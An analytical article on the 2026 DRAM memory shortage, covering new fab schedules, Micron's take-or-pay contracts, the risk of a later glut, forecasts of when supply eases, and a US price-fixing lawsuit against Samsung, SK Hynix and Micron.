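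Apple has asked to use Chinese memory in non-sensitive products, CSIS reported, although the Pentagon lists both of the main Chinese makers as linked to the country's military. In the short run this would help Apple more than phone makers as a whole. Unless ChangXin has spare capacity, selling chips to Apple would leave fewer for its current customers. ChangXin is also turning towards data centres, and in the second quarter of 2026 it earned more from servers than from phones for the first time, according to TrendForce.

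Adding the right kind of capacity takes longer but does increase supply. Micron is spending more than $2 billion on its existing factory in Manassas, Virginia, to quadruple its production of DDR4. Counterpoint Research reported that production started in May 2026 and that Micron expected to have chips approved for customers by the end of the year. This is much faster than building a new fab and directly addresses the car makers' problem, but it will do little for buyers of newer memory.

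## Whether this shortage will end in a glut

Memory prices were still rising at the end of 2026, but investors were already worried about a surplus. In late October SK Hynix reported its highest quarterly revenue ever, yet its shares were just over 50 per cent below their mid-year peak (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The three large memory makers expect the shortage to last until at least 2028, while some analysts expect this boom to end in a glut, as the earlier ones did.

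### The argument from earlier booms

Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, has followed semiconductor cycles since the 1980s. "Same cycle, except bigger amplitude," he told Roytburg in May 2026. In past cycles, he said, companies raced to add capacity whenever prices were high, the new capacity arrived all at once, and prices crashed. Shih recalled a memory executive who, about three years earlier, was waiting for the right point in the cycle to start a fab. He thinks the company should have started building then, while the industry was losing money.

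The consulting firm Deloitte says past price surges lasted 12 to 18 months. By December 2026 this one had lasted about 19 months, but the boom of the 1990s lasted more than three years. Earlier booms ended because supply jumped or large customers stopped buying, not simply because they had gone on for a long time.

### Spending on new fabs

High profits are paying for new fabs, as they did in 1995 and 1996. Deloitte expects the three largest makers to invest about 4.4 times as much in 2027 as in 2024. SK Hynix planned to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in 2026, up from about 30 trillion won in 2025. In *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026), the transcript of a June investor call, Micron put its spending at about $27 billion for the financial year to August 2026 and more than $10 billion a quarter after that.

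Micron's $27 billion of capital spending is about a fifth of its expected revenue for the year, compared with more than 30 per cent for the chip industry at one point in the 1990s boom. The ratio makes Micron's building look more cautious than it is, because soaring prices have inflated its revenue.

The table combines Micron's own dates with those from Wang's *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (2026), EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026) and The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026).

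| Maker and site | Expected date | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, Tongluo (Taiwan) | Mid-2027 | Shipments from an existing fab that Micron bought |
| Micron, first Idaho fab | Mid-2027 | First wafers |
| SK Hynix, Yongin (South Korea) | From 2028 | New DRAM capacity |
| Micron, Hiroshima (Japan) | Second half of 2028 | Micron starts moving in machines |
| Micron, second Idaho fab | Late 2028 | First wafers |
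| SK Hynix, Indiana | Third quarter of 2029 | Volume production of HBM |

The Indiana plant will package HBM, so it will not increase the number of DRAM wafers. Samsung is building too, and Roytburg reported that new fabs from all three makers should reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028.

Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in September that a new fab's output becomes meaningful only a few quarters after its first wafers, according to Swain (2026), in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* puts the time from groundbreaking to meaningful output at three to five years. A fab begun in late 2025, when contract prices began to soar, would therefore reach that point between late 2028 and late 2030. *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell's (2026) analysis for CSIS, lists future overcapacity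 among the risks that the shortage raises for the United States.

### ChangXin and the Korean precedent

In the 1990s, newer Korean makers expanded quickly and helped turn the shortage into a glut. ChangXin (CXMT) could do the same now. It is already the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, according to CSIS.

ChangXin is still much smaller than the three leaders, with about 9 per cent of DRAM revenue. If it increased its output by half, it would add 4 or 5 per cent to world supply, less than a quarter of what the industry adds in a normal year. The true addition would probably be somewhat larger, because ChangXin's memory is cheaper and its share of bits should therefore exceed its share of revenue. ChangXin also faces a barrier that the Korean makers did not. Restrictions on technology exports limit the manufacturing processes that Chinese makers can use, according to IDC's *Why the memory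 market is still tight* (2026).

American limits on buying Chinese chips would not protect the other makers from this competition. When a Chinese phone maker buys from ChangXin, Samsung has to find another customer for the chips it would have sold. ChangXin might also keep expanding in a slump, since the city government of Hefei helped found it and China wants to make more of its own chips.

### Dependence on a few buyers

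Deloitte expected hyperscalers to invest more than $1 trillion in 2026. It cited an estimate that memory would take about 30 per cent of their data-centre investment that year and 36 per cent in 2027.

A modest cut in this spending could bring prices down sharply. If data centres take 65 per cent of all memory and cut their purchases by a tenth, total demand falls by 6.5 per cent while the fabs keep running. For buyers to take all the memory, the price then has to fall by 29 per cent if the elasticity is −0.2, or by 49 per cent if it is −0.1. The 2017–2018 boom ended in much the same way.

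Investors fear that large American technology companies will cut their spending, because data-centre construction has been delayed and returns on AI are in doubt. The Bank of Korea estimated in October that such a cut could leave South Korea's exports up to $100 billion below its forecast, Ganglani reported.

Lower prices would bring some buyers back. Phone makers could restore the memory they had removed from their models, and people who had kept old phones and PCs could replace them. But this added demand would help little in the first months.

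Software could also reduce the need for memory. In March 2026 shares in memory makers fell after Google publicised TurboQuant, a method of compressing the key-value cache, the data that a language model stores about the text it is processing. Each number in the cache normally takes 16 bits. Google's researchers reduced this to about 3.5 bits without losing quality, which makes the cache 78 per cent smaller. The method does not shrink the model itself, so if the cache fills 30 per cent of a processor's memory, compressing it frees about 23 per cent of the total.

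A data-centre owner can use that space to serve more people or process longer texts instead of buying less memory. TurboQuant had no visible effect on prices, since contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by about 60 per cent in the following quarter.

TechInsights argues that buyers have no acceptable substitute for memory, because an AI server with less of it performs worse. But buyers can economise in some servers. Swain cited a TrendForce report that cloud providers and server makers had switched some machines from 96- and 128-gigabyte modules to 32- and 64-gigabyte ones.

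### From about twenty makers to three

About 20 significant companies made DRAM in the mid-1990s. Mergers in 1998 and 1999 reduced that number, and later slumps removed most of the rest. Qimonda, the successor to Siemens' memory business, became insolvent in 2009. Elpida, which NEC and Hitachi had formed from their DRAM operations, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it the next year.

A large maker has more reason to limit its output than a small one. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.2, a maker with 5 per cent of the market that produces 10 per cent more adds 0.5 per cent to world supply. The price drops by 2.5 per cent, and the maker's revenue rises by 7 per cent. If a maker with 35 per cent of the market produces 10 per cent more, it adds 3.5 per cent to supply. The price drops by 16 per cent, and the maker's revenue falls by 7 per cent.

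This should make a glut less likely than in the 1990s, but the same three makers dominated the market before the slumps of 2018–2019 and 2022–2023. Both times, demand fell faster than they cut production, and in 2022 Samsung at first cut prices to win market share.

Finer manufacturing processes also bring smaller gains than they used to, and Micron expects its average cost per bit of DRAM to rise. Higher costs would eventually stop prices from falling, but only at a much lower level. Micron's gross margin was 84.9 per cent in the quarter to May 2026, so production costs were about 15 cents per dollar of sales. If those costs stayed the same, Micron's prices could fall by 60 per cent and its gross margin would still be about 62 per cent, roughly equal to its best quarter in earlier booms.

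### HBM as hidden capacity

HBM gives makers some protection because they agree on volumes with customers before producing it. Hutcheson thought this was making memory less cyclical, although it remained fundamentally cyclical.

Makers can switch wafers from HBM to conventional DRAM if HBM orders fall. TrendForce forecast that HBM would take 22 of every 100 DRAM wafers at the end of 2026. If customers then cut their HBM orders by a quarter, makers could move 5.5 of those wafers to conventional DRAM and raise its output by 7 per cent without a new fab. Memory makers also had ways to raise output without new fabs before the glut of 1996. If AI spending fell, the switch from HBM could therefore make a glut of conventional DRAM worse.

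### What the long-term agreements bind buyers to

The new multi-year agreements are the clearest difference from earlier booms. According to the Korean news site iNews24, Mehrotra told a conference in August that the industry's old "long-term" agreements lasted only 12 months and did not require anyone to buy.

Most of Micron's new agreements last until the end of 2030, while those with car suppliers generally last three years. They are take-or-pay contracts, so customers have to pay for the agreed volume even if they do not want the memory, and Mehrotra said the contracts have no exit clause. The largest agreements generally set a minimum price and, for existing products, a maximum price equal to the market price in the second quarter of 2026. A few have a fixed price or follow the market price.

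Fourteen of the 16 agreements Micron had signed by June guarantee it about $100 billion in revenue. This is the minimum Micron can enforce (S&P Global, 2026), and it expects to earn far more. Spread over four and a half years, the guarantee averages about $22 billion a year, while Micron expected $50 billion in revenue in the summer quarter alone.

Micron has not published its minimum prices, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Mehrotra said the agreements covered about a quarter of revenue, which would be $50 billion a year at the summer's rate. The guaranteed $22 billion is 44 per cent of that. On the June call, Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, suggested a minimum of about $700 for a 64-gigabyte server module that then cost $1,500, or 47 per cent. Mehrotra would not confirm a price but said the margin at the minimum would be well above any earlier peak. At 44 to 47 per cent of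 the summer price, the margin would be about 70 per cent, which is consistent with his statement.

The price in these contracts could therefore fall by more than half without any customer breaking its contract. The contracts protect Micron from losses on the agreed volumes much better than from a large drop in profit. They could also make a crash worse for everyone else, because customers with contracts would have to keep buying at the minimum price and would need to buy less on the open market, where the price could fall further.

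Customers also promised Micron $22 billion in security, about $18 billion of it in cash and the rest in letters of credit. Those who walk away do not get their money back, according to Fortune (2026). But if the market price fell 30 per cent below the minimum price, customers would save $30 billion on $100 billion of purchases by buying elsewhere, more than the $22 billion they would lose. Micron could still sue them for the full amount, so they would probably try to renegotiate first. Micron might agree in order to keep their future business, especially as four of these customers are very large. It will also return most of the deposits in the second half of the term, when many of the new fabs should be running.

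The other two makers have published fewer terms. SK Hynix has agreements covering more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Samsung was moving 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements, according to Chen's *Samsung* (2026).

A contract does not always secure supply for the buyer either. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory-module company Team Group, said in November that the company could not get enough memory under its contracts and had to pay 30 to 50 per cent more on the spot market (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

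These agreements may even encourage makers to build too much. Micron says the agreements give it more confidence to invest. If customers signed for more than they need for fear of running short, makers are now building fabs for demand that may not last. In November, Micron's customers were receiving about half of the DRAM they requested, EconoTimes reported. Customers who expected this had good reason to request twice what they needed.

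### When forecasters expect the shortage to end

Forecasts range from a clear improvement in 2027 to a shortage that lasts through 2030. One of the most optimistic for buyers comes from the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell (Chiang, 2026).

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | June 2026 | Shortage continues beyond 2027 in key segments | IDC |
| Samsung | July 2026 | Worse in 2027 than in 2026, lasting through 2028 | Chen |
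| Deloitte | Mid-2026 | Tight supply and high prices possibly until 2029 or 2030 | Deloitte |
| TechInsights | 2026 | High prices for years | TechInsights |
| Sigmaintell | September 2026 | Much smaller gap in 2027, possible downturn in 2029 | Chiang |
| Micron | September 2026 | 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026, no date for balance | Swain |
| SK Hynix | October 2026 | Shortage could last through 2030 | Ganglani |
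| Team Group | November 2026 | Worst until mid-2027, balance in late 2028 at the earliest | Herbst |

Counterpoint's Neil Shah responded to Micron's forecast by advising companies to choose carefully which equipment to upgrade and which to keep longer.

Memory makers gain when customers expect scarcity, because worried customers accept higher prices and longer contracts. In July, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that 2027 would bring the industry's worst shortage ever. SK Hynix had just raised $26.5 billion by selling shares in the United States, according to 杨's *SK海力士CEO：2027年将迎来史上最严重存储芯片短缺*. The same article described SK Hynix's long-term contracts as a hedge against oversupply, which suggests that the company takes that risk seriously. Team Group was also earning record profits from the shortage.

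Memory makers have been too optimistic before, as Samsung was in early 2019. Customers' deposits are better evidence than the makers' forecasts, because buyers have deposited $18 billion in the expectation that memory will be scarce.

Supply will probably stay tight through most of 2027, given the schedules for the new fabs. A surplus before 2028 would probably require a fall in demand, which can happen within months, as it did in late 2018. The risk of a glut grows from 2028, because AI companies will have to keep buying more memory just to use the new fabs' output. Deloitte's forecast and the memory makers' long-term forecasts depend equally on continued demand from hyperscalers.

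### Whether makers are holding back supply

Some critics say memory makers are keeping supply short on purpose. IDC wrote in June that the makers were exercising "deliberate capacity discipline" and that supply "is being managed". Micron says it is trying to get as much output as possible from its fabs, and blames slow expansion on obstacles to building new ones. Ben Bajarin gave Tom's Hardware another innocent explanation, that chipmakers remain very worried about overcapacity because their industry is cyclical.

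In June 2026 a class action in a US federal court accused Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of colluding and using their move to HBM as an excuse to keep ordinary DRAM scarce (Saleem, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, And Micron Now Face A US Federal Class-Action Lawsuit*).

The memory makers Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the US to conspiring to fix DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002. Samsung paid a $300 million fine, and Hynix, now SK Hynix, paid $185 million. Micron avoided prosecution by cooperating with the Justice Department's investigation. The new suit cites earlier price fixing (GamingBolt, *Three Biggest RAM Makers Sued for Price-Fixing DRAM, Causing Supply Shortage*, 2026).

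Proving an agreement is harder without such confessions. Federal courts have twice refused to infer one merely because makers cut production at the same time, according to *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* (James, 2026). The plaintiffs in the 2026 suit cite the makers' shift to HBM as further evidence of an agreement.

In November a California judge refused to dismiss the price-fixing lawsuit against Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix, according to TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* reported that the judge found collusion plausible and compared the makers to "hawks flying in formation". At this stage an American court considers only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support the claim, so it has not decided that the makers colluded.

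Forecasts that DRAM shipments will grow by 20 per cent or more in 2026 do not suggest an ordinary production cut. Makers held back more in 2023, when they started few new fabs, but they were losing money and each had good reason to wait. A maker with a third of the market can also gain by limiting its output without any agreement with its rivals, and doing so alone is generally legal.

The plaintiffs' best evidence may be that makers planned to give HBM a growing share of wafers in 2026, although a wafer of DDR5 had begun to earn more than one of HBM. Existing contracts and the higher HBM prices expected for 2027 can explain the plan, so it does not prove collusion either.

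### Calls for government action

The nine American industry associations wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask for a share of existing memory for consumer goods. They also asked for more capacity in the United States and allied countries, trade deals to strengthen supply chains, a review of CHIPS Act funding and changes to rules that limit supply. According to CSIS, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio urged Lutnick to put domestic needs first when dealing with the three memory makers, citing the effects on the car industry.

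The makers replied that government action on prices or production could "distort" the market and make the shortage worse. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but new subsidies do carry a risk, because a subsidised fab begun in 2027 would reach meaningful output between 2030 and 2032, possibly during a glut. Converting existing factories would be quicker, and CSIS suggests that memory makers could partner with other chipmakers that have suitable ones.

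Apple's proposal to buy Chinese memory could also take effect sooner, but it faces legal and political obstacles. The Pentagon took ChangXin and the NAND maker YMTC off its list of companies linked to China's military in February 2026, then put them back without explaining why. YMTC is also subject to American export controls. One compromise would allow companies to use Chinese chips only in products sold in China. The three large makers oppose opening the market to Chinese rivals. Large orders from Apple would give ChangXin and YMTC more money and more reason to build fabs, which would help buyers during the shortage but add to any later glut.
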